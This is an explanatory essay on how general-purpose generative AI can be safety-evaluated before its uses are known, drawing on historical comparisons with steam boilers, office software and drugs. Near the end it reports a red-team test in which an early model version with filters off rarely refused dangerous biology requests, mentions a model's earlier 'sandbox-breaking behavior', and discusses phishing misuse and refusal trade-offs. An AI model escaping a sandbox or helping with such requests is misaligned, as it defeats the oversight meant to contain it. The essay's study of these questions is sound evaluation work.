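# Evaluating general-purpose generative AI when its uses and users are not yet known

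## What a safety evaluation needs to know, and what is missing

General-purpose generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, produces new text, images, sound or video on request, and its developers offer it for many tasks instead of one. A safety evaluation measures a system's risk of causing harm, or the harm it has already caused, and judges the result against a standard. Developers do much of this work before release, when most of the products that will contain the software do not exist yet.

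### From one model to many uses

A generative AI system is built on a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During pre-training, the organisation that trains the model, known as the developer, feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. A language model is trained to fill in missing words, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this training aims at no other task. To fill the gaps well, the model has to build up an internal representation of text, which it can later use to translate, summarise or write code. Further training then shapes its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. The result is a general-purpose model.

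Most people never use a model on its own. They use a system, which is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other software. An application puts a system to a particular use, such as tutoring or customer service. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs an application on someone else's model.

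European law defines "deployer" differently. Under the AI Act's definitions, published online as the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A hospital that merely buys a chatbot is therefore a deployer, while a firm that builds a product around a model is a "downstream provider".

Applying a model to a new task used to be slow and expensive, because each task needed its own data and engineers, but it is now very cheap. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives examples from policing: the model that drafts an officer's email can also summarise a witness statement or sort reports about people at risk, and each extra application takes about as much work as writing the prompt. Almost a billion people used general-purpose systems by the end of 2025,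 according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system's user base is everyone who uses it, with their differing needs, skills and vulnerabilities. A context of use is narrower and covers who uses the system, for what, in which setting, and who else is affected.

### The steps of an evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, breaks the work into steps. The evaluator first picks a risk, such as bias. Risks like this can't be observed directly, so the evaluator has to find something measurable to stand in for it, perhaps how strongly a system associates certain occupations with men or women. The evaluator then measures this and judges whether the result is good enough. A common instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. Some looser evaluations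 begin with open-ended probing, and these often supply the questions for stricter tests later.

Attempts to measure a risk can be badly flawed. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of harmful stereotyping that relied on associations between pairs of words, some of which were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A separate problem is that the final judgement depends on what the system is for. A rate of factual errors that is acceptable in a writing tool for novelists could be unacceptable in a news service, so an evaluator can't judge the result until someone specifies the use.

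When an AI is built for one task, evaluators already have that information. To test a tool that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, for example, its developers hold back some past cases with known outcomes, run the tool on them and count the errors, which they can break down by age or ethnicity. As Wang and colleagues put it, such evaluations have a self-evident target, and evaluators can specify in advance the inputs that the tool will receive. Knowing what to measure did not make these tools safe, and Relins and Birks concede that the tools' record in criminal justice is poor.

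### One answer, three risks

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. The chatbot gives the correct limit for a healthy adult and warns that taking more can damage the liver. A benchmark of medical facts would score this answer as right.

The question might come from a pharmacist who half remembers the figure. She has a reference book and would probably spot a mistake, so even a wrong answer would be unlikely to hurt anyone. It might also come from a worried parent with a feverish child. The figure is correct for adults, but the parent is too tired to notice that the question never mentioned a child, so a correct answer can lead to an overdose. Or it might come from a person in crisis who is thinking about suicide. For that person, the warning about the liver is the dangerous part of the answer, and a safe reply would have pointed towards help.

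In the AI Act definitions on the European Commission's site, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both differ across these three people, even though the answer they read is the same. No obvious rewrite suits all three. A flat refusal might protect the person in crisis, but it leaves the parent guessing at a dose. Asking for the patient's age and weight would help the parent but mildly annoy the pharmacist.

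*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety scores change when the evaluator knows who the user is. The study put questions about health and personal finance, modelled on real Reddit posts, to three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another AI model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health advice and hardly changed on financial advice. For clients of low vulnerability, scores stayed level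 or rose slightly.

The size of that drop deserves only modest weight, because nobody checked the judge's scores against a large set of expert ratings. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the pattern held for all three models and both subjects. That seems a little generous, because one judge model scored everything, and it would produce the same pattern if it gave lower scores whenever a client was described as vulnerable. Still, the painkiller example would lead one to expect a drop.

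### Three layers of context

Weidinger and colleagues borrow from safety engineering to bring this kind of information into an evaluation. Safety engineers once checked a machine part by part and added up the results. This worked acceptably for hazardous materials in closed processes, but much less well once software and people began to interact freely, so they began studying whole systems, including the people in them. Weidinger and colleagues propose the same change for generative AI and sort evaluations into three layers.

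The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its outputs, including whether it works for them, whether they trust it too much and how it affects them over time. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

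Misinformation is the paper's worked example. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a system produces false statements, for instance by checking its output against Wikipedia or by using a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which tests how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. The resulting error rate is useful, but it doesn't measure how many people would be misled. A dull, plausible falsehood may mislead thousands, while a video of a scuba-diving cat will mislead almost nobody even though it is false.

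Testing whether people believe a falsehood is part of the human interaction layer and requires human participants. Researchers can ask volunteers to tell synthetic pictures from real ones, or record their opinions before and after they read generated text. The results vary with the person's existing views, their trust in the source and the design of the application. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence of two effects that a test of the model alone would miss: people believe false information more readily in video than in text, and labelling some items "fake" can make the unlabelled ones look more believable.

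A safety evaluation also needs to cover effects that no single reader experiences. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported it as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. The generator produced the image, but the dip also required newsrooms to pass it on and investors to believe them. Researchers can try to forecast such effects, but can measure them only once a system is in wide use.

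In practice, evaluators have mostly worked at the capability layer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of human interaction and fewer than 10% considered broader context. Those figures are three years old, but the framework is still in use. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) applies it to AI agents at work, meaning systems that pursue goals with tools and little supervision. The paper also adds effects between people, such as a manager directing staff differently because an AI system has set the targets.

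The imbalance is probably partly a matter of convenience, since a capability test needs only the system, while a user study normally needs an application and users. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that behavioural experiments are a partial exception. These experiments test for general mechanisms, such as people's readiness to believe what fits their views, so they can begin before anyone has designed a product. However, behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to a particular clinic or classroom.

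### What the evaluator does not know

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) write that every evaluation is incomplete, but that the gaps are plainest for "general-purpose" systems whose applications and user base are not yet defined or understood. Others had likened these systems to steam engines and office automation. If the systems are that open-ended, evaluators struggle to identify the applications, groups of users or institutions in which to test them. Weidinger and colleagues write cautiously of a "supposed open-endedness" and suggest hypothetical use cases as a partial remedy.

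Others have made the same observation as Google DeepMind. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) quotes another 2023 framework, which describes generative models as having no predefined application, sector or use case and as "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Three years after that framework, Relins and Birks write that the technology still has no defined operational scope and that a model will attempt any task a person can put into words.

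Other products also have unexpected uses. People do all sorts of things with personal computers, and doctors prescribe drugs for conditions outside the approved label. Weidinger and colleagues accept this in their 2025 paper but point out that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose, which leaves evaluators with vague targets such as "general intelligence". Even in medicine, where drug makers test in stages, regulators learn some of what they need to know from patients afterwards. For example, reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

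To test a system in context, an evaluator has to write scenarios, which are descriptions of a context of use specific enough to run a test in. An example is a parent with a sick child using a general chatbot on a phone at night. Choosing which scenarios to write requires knowing something about how people use the system. It is more useful to split the lack of that knowledge into three difficulties than to treat it as one, as Weidinger and colleagues do, because the missing information is in a different place each time.

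Surveys and usage logs cannot reveal some uses of a model because nobody has yet built the systems that make them possible. An evaluator who thought of a language model only as a conversation partner had little reason to ask what it would do with a web browser and a means of payment. Developers have since built software around models that lets them plan, remember and act, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists online purchases among the tasks that one popular agent performs.

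Other uses exist, but the developer cannot see them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it unmonitored on their own machines. A firm can also adapt a model to a new purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the firm's own data, and Wang and colleagues note that the original builders may not know how or why. Sometimes even the deployer does not know about a use. Relins and Birks describe police staff who take up AI tools on their own initiative, alongside the official programmes. In all these cases somebody knows about the use, and an evaluator could in principle ask them.

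A developer who knows about a use may still not know how common it is. Developers already know that people ask chatbots about medicines, and Kempermann and colleagues write of millions who seek advice on health, money and careers. But a developer who knows that people ask the painkiller question may not know how many of them are pharmacists, how many are parents and how many are in crisis. All three may type the same sentence, so even a complete record of the questions could leave the developer guessing at the proportions.

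## Steam engines and office automation as comparisons

Long before generative AI, manufacturers were selling machines for uses they could not list. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that others had likened generative AI to steam engines and office automation. If the comparison holds, the history of both should show how people tested a product before they knew what it would be for, and which harms the tests missed.

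### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists' definition of a general-purpose technology goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The Economist's *The AI boom* summarises their three criteria: many industries must use the technology, it must have an inherent potential for continued improvement, and it must lead to "innovational complementarities", meaning that the industries adopting it start to innovate as well. Steam power meets all three criteria. Mines, factories, railways and ships used it, engineers improved it for more than a century, and it made new inventions such as the locomotive possible.

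In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a working paper titled *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* It reviews economic theory and early evidence and finds that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three characteristics, but concludes only that it has considerable potential to qualify. Some caution is reasonable, because follow-on inventions take time. According to the paper, productivity gains may also come late and will probably come largely through those inventions.

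Even if generative AI clearly met all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, knowing this would help an evaluator very little. None of the criteria concerns harm, and they describe a technology as a whole, whereas an evaluator tests one product. Steam power, for example, was general-purpose, even though an individual engine might be used only to pump water out of one mine.

### Where the comparison comes from

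Weidinger and colleagues support the comparison with steam engines and office automation by citing *Power and Progress* (2023), a history by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson of the struggle over who gains from new technology. They cite the whole book without a page number, so it is unclear whether Acemoglu and Johnson make this comparison themselves or Weidinger and colleagues drew it from the book's general argument.

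That argument is about power and jobs. According to Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Acemoglu and Johnson's book treats AI as a technology that firms will probably use to automate work, though they could choose otherwise. Earlier software was also used to automate work, because it was best suited to routine tasks. In an article for IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, Acemoglu reported that he and his co-authors had found firms then using AI mostly for simple, routine clerical work, which disrupted wages and jobs but raised productivity only slightly.

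So what employers did with the technology does parallel office automation, but this has no direct bearing on whether anyone could have tested the product before selling it. To answer that, one has to look at how people tested steam engines and office software.

### Why boilers exploded

The only known use of the first steam engines, built by Thomas Savery and Thomas Newcomen, was pumping water, mainly out of mines. They did little else for most of the eighteenth century. James Watt's improvements, including an engine that could turn a shaft, made steam practical for factories, but it spread slowly. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that Watt and his partner had erected fewer than 500 engines in Great Britain by 1800. Watt had patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not overtake water as a source of industrial power until the 1830s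 in Britain and the 1860s in America, according to The Economist.

Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam, at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but Watt opposed it because he expected explosions. When his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States went ahead with high-pressure engines. These first came into wide use on steamboats, where explosions scalded passengers, hit them with flying iron or threw them into the water to drown. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, tells this history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a paper from the early 1990s that IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021.

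Almost all the danger of a steam engine came from its boiler, the closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. As Leveson explains, engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the engine's cylinder but understood much less about how pressure built up in a boiler or what corrosion did to it. They added a safety valve to let steam out when the pressure rose too high, and a lead plug meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because the engineers had misunderstood the cause and partly because they had assumed that careful, competent people would run the machines.

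People often ran steam engines unsafely. Yodaiken (2005), in *Why programs fail and get hacked*, quotes the historian Richard Hills on an explosion at Greenwich in 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without opening the safety valve. Bartrip reports that boiler-minders put bricks on safety valves to get more pressure, and that a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

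### Experiments and laws in the United States

The US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats in 1824, but its members had almost no information about boilers, and the proposal died. Mechanics and craftsmen in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute that year to promote "the mechanic arts", as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Institute to investigate, and historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

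*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836. The experimenters blew up test boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also tested the theory that cold water entering a hot, nearly dry boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure, and found that the pressure fell further as they injected more water. Finally, they showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

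These experiments could be done without a boat, and the results applied to boilers in general, so a mill owner could have used them as well as a ship's engineer. But very few people read them. Only 500 copies of the Institute's separate report were printed, and confusion about the causes continued until the Commissioner of Patents republished long extracts in 1849, in 10,000 copies. Some of the old theories survived even after that. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) mentions an English jury that still blamed decomposed steam for an explosion in 1866, though the likely cause was a manhole that had weakened the boiler's shell.

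Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. The law gave them no criteria, and their only income was the five dollars the boat's owner paid for each visit. Most inspectors just looked at the boiler. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test.

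The explosions continued, with seven in the eight months before the second law killing more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time Congress set up a proper inspection service, headed by nine supervising inspectors, according to Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. An inspector had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test once a year, filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case, an adequate water supply and boiler plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots.

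Leveson writes that the 1852 law corrected the problems with steamboat boilers. Using estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers, Langlois and colleagues found that travel had already been getting safer for years. In 1835 there was roughly one explosion for every 45 million miles that people travelled, and by 1851 there was one for every 180 million. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law the rate dropped sharply, to about one explosion per 460 million miles in 1853. Their model predicts one per 105 million if the earlier trend had continued.

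That drop is good evidence that the second law worked, but weaker evidence that the pressure test did. Langlois and colleagues think the test was especially important, but the licences, locked valves and water supply rules came in at the same time, and better gauges and pumps had come into wide use shortly before. Their statistics cannot separate the effects of these changes. They do suggest that an inspection with a defined test and an independent income for the inspector achieved something that the vague inspections of 1838 had not.

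### Inspection in Britain

Britain also had many boiler explosions. For boilers on land, Bartrip gives 2 recorded explosions and 3 deaths in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Record-keeping improved over the period, so the early figures are too low. Even so, from about 1840 to 1869 deaths seem to have risen faster than the total power of the country's stationary engines.

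Manchester manufacturers responded in 1855 by forming a voluntary association, partly to prevent government intervention. Its inspectors regularly checked members' boilers and gave advice. Insurance companies soon offered inspections as well. But by 1870 fewer than 20,000 boilers were independently inspected, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000, and the owners who had them inspected were probably the careful ones. Inspectors could not shut a boiler down. If an owner ignored their advice, an insurer could only refuse to renew the policy, and some condemned boilers stayed in use until they exploded.

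Parliament never regulated boilers as strictly as Congress had regulated steamboats. An 1882 law required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade, a government department, hold an inquiry into each one. It did not require boilers to be inspected beforehand or boiler-minders to prove they knew their job, which the trade unions had wanted. By then deaths had been falling for about a decade, even though more boilers were in use. Bartrip suggests several reasons, including mild steel in place of wrought iron, better riveting, private inspection and more careful management, but can't say how much each contributed.

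By 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States. Leveson credits Britain's lower toll to standards that it finally enforced. That is hard to accept as the main explanation, at least for boilers on land, because by Bartrip's account the British laws were so mild. The totals are also not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country. They do show that explosions had become rare in at least one industrial country while steam was still in wide use.

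### What a boiler test could find

Testers could largely judge a boiler safe without knowing what it would drive, because the main hazard lay in the boiler itself. If its iron can hold one and a half times the working pressure, it can do so in a cotton mill or a hotel kitchen. In 1817 a parliamentary committee recommended testing the boilers of passenger steamships and fitting them with two safety valves, each set to open at a third of the test pressure.

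Records of past boiler explosions allow a rough check on how much such a test could find. Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurance company, collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could assign a cause to 649 of the explosions. The right-hand column below adds a judgement, not Marten's, about when a tester might have found the problem.

| Cause | Explosions | When a tester might have found it |
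|---|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion, or decayed plates and rivets | 145 | During later inspections |
| Too much pressure, often from a blocked or overloaded safety valve | 137 | By watching how people ran the boiler |
| Faulty construction, missing braces or late repairs | 125 | Mostly before sale |
| Collapse of internal tubes, generally because they were too weak | 119 | Mostly before sale |
| Low water, mineral deposits or bad installation | 114 | After installation |
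| Outside causes such as lightning or fire | 9 | Not by testing the boiler |

On this reading, a test before sale could have prevented at most two-fifths of the explosions with a known cause. Marten admits that many of the causes he lists are probably wrong, so the fraction is only a rough estimate. Still, a large share of the problems began after the boiler left the factory. Annual inspection could catch some of these, because the inspector could see where the boiler was installed and who looked after it.

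Steamboats complicate the argument further, because the way a boiler was used changed the physical hazard. Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept the fire going while passengers got on and off, to avoid losing time building up steam again. But the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the boat's main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated the exposed metal and weakened it. A strong new boiler could pass a pressure test and still fail this way. The remedy was a separate pump that worked while the boat stood still, but an engineer had to know that boats stop at docks to see the need for it.

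How many people an explosion hurt depended on where the boiler was. Bartrip opens with a boiler that burst in a bobbin factory next to a school while the children were playing outside, burying 25 of them and killing eight. Marten describes a type of large round boiler that was as likely to explode as any, but he could find few records of its explosions because these boilers mostly stood in isolated spots at coal mines and seldom hurt enough people to attract attention. Present-day safety engineers make the same point when they say that safety depends on context.

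American lawmakers also ended up sorting boilers by use. The 1852 Act did not cover ferries, tugs, towing boats or any steamer under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, nor did it cover locomotives or factories. Under the 1838 Act, a court had to decide whether the rules applied to a ferry that never left its own state, according to an opinion in Federal Cases. Congress had picked out passenger steamboats because large numbers of people had died on them, although a boiler driving a sawmill could be just as weak.

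Pressure tests on boilers could not predict how steam would change work and towns. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Applications and Controversy*, a review of the economics, describes how historians trace the steam engine's effects on economies, institutions and social structures, but they do so in hindsight. Those effects depended on decisions that no boilermaker controlled, such as where owners built their mills, how long they made people work in them, and how courts treated injured workers. Bartrip explains that for much of the nineteenth century an injured British worker could not win damages from an employer if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury.

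### Software for any office

Word processors, databases and spreadsheets had even less of a fixed purpose than a boiler. A company that sold a spreadsheet program knew that buyers would calculate with numbers, but not whether the numbers would be wages, rainfall or drug stocks. Programmers could still check in advance that a spreadsheet added correctly, a database found the right record and a word processor saved a letter in full. Like a boiler's pressure test, these checks held for every customer.

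Users can also make mistakes with software that works correctly. Suppose a clerk writes a formula to total a column but stops one row short. The program correctly adds the cells the clerk chose, but the total is wrong. That error might put a chess club's subscriptions out by a few pounds, or leave a hospital ward short of insulin. The seller can make such mistakes less likely, for instance by adding a warning when a formula skips a neighbouring cell, but it cannot estimate how much harm they will do without knowing what is in the column.

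The harm a program does also depends on how it fits into people's work. Leveson describes operators who are asked to check data on a screen and press the enter key to confirm it. Having found few errors, they get into the habit of pressing the key several times in a row without checking. She also describes a major airline, known for excellent maintenance, that gave its staff a program to help them decide on repairs. The quality of maintenance fell because staff relied on the program and stopped taking responsibility. It rose again when the airline changed the program to give only information, and only on request. Leveson gives no figures, so this is an anecdote, but a test of the program's advice alone would probably not have predicted these changes in quality.

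Effects on jobs are even further from anything the seller could test. IEA (2025), a lecture for the International Economic Association, includes clerical software among the technologies that took over many tasks of American workers without a college education in the 1970s and 1980s. The lecture distinguishes such automation from new sources of energy, which need not automate anyone's work. Steam engines and office automation are therefore a slightly odd pair, since the first is a source of power and the second is something employers do to jobs.

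*Power and Progress*, as quoted in Mind Matters (2023), says that automation eliminated jobs in better-paid fields such as car-making, electronics and office work, and that these losses raised inequality more than competition from Chinese imports did. The claim covers robots and machine tools as well as software, so we can't use it to separate out the effect of the word processor. The outcome also depended on more than the technology. Gans reports Acemoglu and Johnson's finding that employers made different choices in countries where workers had more power, and that firms there still competed successfully in world markets. If so, the same software could eliminate a typist's job in one country and change her daily work in another.

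### Drugs outside their approved use

Drugs, by comparison, undergo much stricter testing before sale. Regulators approve a drug for the conditions and patients listed on its label, but doctors may also prescribe it "off-label" for other uses. In their 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues consider off-label uses and unexpected side effects nearly impossible to anticipate before release, especially in groups the trials barely covered, because many problems arise only from complex interactions at the point of use.

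Reports made after a product is on sale can improve the next round of tests. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medical devices, where a US database revealed failures linked to patients' race, and health officials responded with guidelines on whom to include in trials.

Something similar happened with cars, whose makers do not know where their customers will drive. The industry first blamed accidents on bad drivers and responded with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to how well cars protected their occupants in a crash. European rules later covered pedestrians and cyclists too. A crash test does not require knowing where the car will be driven, but it took years of accidents to work out what to measure and whom to protect.

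Off-label drugs are in one way more like generative AI than boilers are, because a sound product can cause harm when given to the wrong person. A drug's original trials remain useful when it is prescribed off-label. If a painkiller damages the liver above a certain dose, it will probably do so whatever the doctor prescribes it for, although a child or someone taking other medicines may be at risk at a lower dose.

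But an off-label use departs from a use that somebody has tested, and a general-purpose model has no tested use to start from and no label listing the conditions and patients it is meant for. A prescribed drug also reaches the patient through a doctor, who knows something about that patient and can notice if things go wrong. Usually nobody plays that role when the tired parent asks a chatbot about a dose. A parent who acts on a misleading answer may never connect it with what happened afterwards, and then there will be no report to learn from.

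### Where the comparisons fail

Generative AI is intentionally open-ended. Newcomen built his steam engine as a pump, and later uses came one at a time as other engineers redesigned it. Once an engine was installed in a mill, it had a single job, and an inspector could examine it there. A chatbot may help the same person with a recipe and a tax return within five minutes.

Office software was open-ended too, though in a more limited way. Leveson describes a computer as a general-purpose machine that becomes a special-purpose one when given a set of instructions. Programmers write the instructions for a payroll program and can test it before anyone relies on it. With generative AI, users supply many of the instructions in their prompts, after the developer has finished testing. Spreadsheets fall between the two because users write their own formulas, but formulas can only calculate, whereas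 users can request almost anything in a prompt.

A generative model can also respond differently to the same input, because developers usually build some randomness into how it picks its words. A boiler that holds its test pressure one day will hold it the next unless it is damaged, and a spreadsheet gives the same total every time. One good answer from a model is therefore weaker evidence than one successful pressure test. If a model answers a question dangerously once in every thousand tries, an evaluator who asks it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people ask the same question, about a thousand will get the dangerous answer.

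The comparison with boilers does not cover conversation. In their 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues point to a new class of risks from long-running social contact with AI systems, such as harmful relationships, which may develop unexpectedly. The airline's mechanics came to depend on a program that only gave advice. A system that remembers its users, answers at any hour and sounds sympathetic gives people many more reasons to depend on it. Testing for this requires following people over time, and Weidinger and colleagues found few published studies that did.

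Finally, boilers blew up one at a time, and in Britain's worst decade on record the average explosion killed between one and two people. Steam also spread over decades, so engineers had time to learn from early disasters. Chatbots went from a novelty to almost a billion users in about three years. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, a single update can change the answers all those people receive, so a mistake missed in testing can reach them within hours.

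The same reach makes repairs much easier. No Victorian engineer could have strengthened every boiler in Britain overnight, whereas a developer can correct a model for everyone who uses it through the company's own service. In their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that evaluators have the most influence over a technology early on but better information later. Software updates soften the dilemma because developers can still act on what they learn late, although updates take resources. Updates help much less with models whose weights people have already downloaded, because those people can keep running the old version, just as some mill owners kept using boilers that no insurer would cover.

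## Whether a model can be judged safe before its use is known

Two arguments from 2024 suggest that nobody can test a general-purpose model for safety without knowing how it will be used. The first is that harm depends on facts about the use, which the model usually doesn't have. The second is that engineers can only test a product against a defined purpose, and a system meant for everything doesn't have one. Boilers were different, because much of the danger came from the boiler itself, so an inspector could test one without knowing what it would drive.

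### The phishing email

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument about missing facts in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to it. A model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails at all to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email.

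The argument has three steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on facts about how somebody uses it.
2. The model often lacks those facts when it produces the output.
3. So examining the model cannot settle most questions about misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the first step with two more examples. A model that never wrote anything false could still help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and then add misleading context. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it didn't help.

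They grant a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. Text that a model has memorised from copyrighted works is another exception. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but removed that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still noted that many developers refuse all requests for nudes, and called this a worthwhile trade-off.

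A rule built into a model can make sense even when the model lacks the fact that decides whether a request is harmful. Refusing all requests for nudes affects most users little, whereas refusing all requests for emails would make the model nearly useless. Such a rule is cruder because it also blocks harmless requests, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many it blocks.

Step 2 is weaker now than it was in 2024, when people mostly used models to produce text. An AI agent with a browser and an email account might look up the recipient, build the fake login page and send the message, so the malicious part would be visible to it. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated attacks like this and wanted red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to give early warning of them. But the argument is as strong as before when a careful criminal gets the email from one model and builds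 the page somewhere else.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless. O'Keefe's reply is about where to put safeguards, not whether anyone can judge the model safe. A developer can reduce harm by training a model to refuse certain requests without knowing how much harm remains.

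A test from late 2026 supports O'Keefe on safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, examined several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The versions shared the same model but had different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused a set of dangerous requests about biology. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. Examining the model by itself exposed a weakness that ordinary customers would not have noticed, because versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests all along. Without the update, the product would have depended entirely on its filters. However, a model could recognise these requests as dangerous from their wording, while a phishing email is hard to recognise because its wording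 is innocent.

A model's risk also depends on its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. In 2024 they reported that the use of openly released models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published flaws in a test. Mythos is not openly released, so this doesn't contradict the earlier estimate. But it is hard to believe that releasing such a model would still add little risk. The main change is in what models can do, and an evaluator has to examine the model to find that out.

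The essay's conclusion is also narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor limit it mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They agree that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. If a chatbot gives the wrong daily limit for a painkiller, the answer is wrong whether a pharmacist or a parent asks, so a tester can find the mistake without knowing who the users will be. A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology made the similar point that people can use aeroplanes and medicines to do terrible things, but regulators still make sure that both are safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use.

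### A system meant for everything

The safety of general-purpose models is hard to judge because their ordinary use is unclear. Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres made this point in a 2024 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything yet seen. Most of the paper traces the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres also argue briefly that engineers need a defined purpose and defined operating conditions to test a system's safety properly, and that a system meant for everything has neither. They then ask why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

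ChatGPT is not AGI in their sense, but OpenAI offers it for almost any task, so it is reasonable to try applying the argument to it.

Their description of engineering is broadly accurate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes functional safety assessment, a standard method in regulated industries, as a check that a system performs safely in its "intended real-world environment". *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a former engineer at a research and development firm, lists the practices that made the firm's products reliable, including understanding exactly what a product should do in every situation that matters. The essay then gives the example of an AGI told to found and run a company, and concludes that nobody could list what the AGI should do in every situation.

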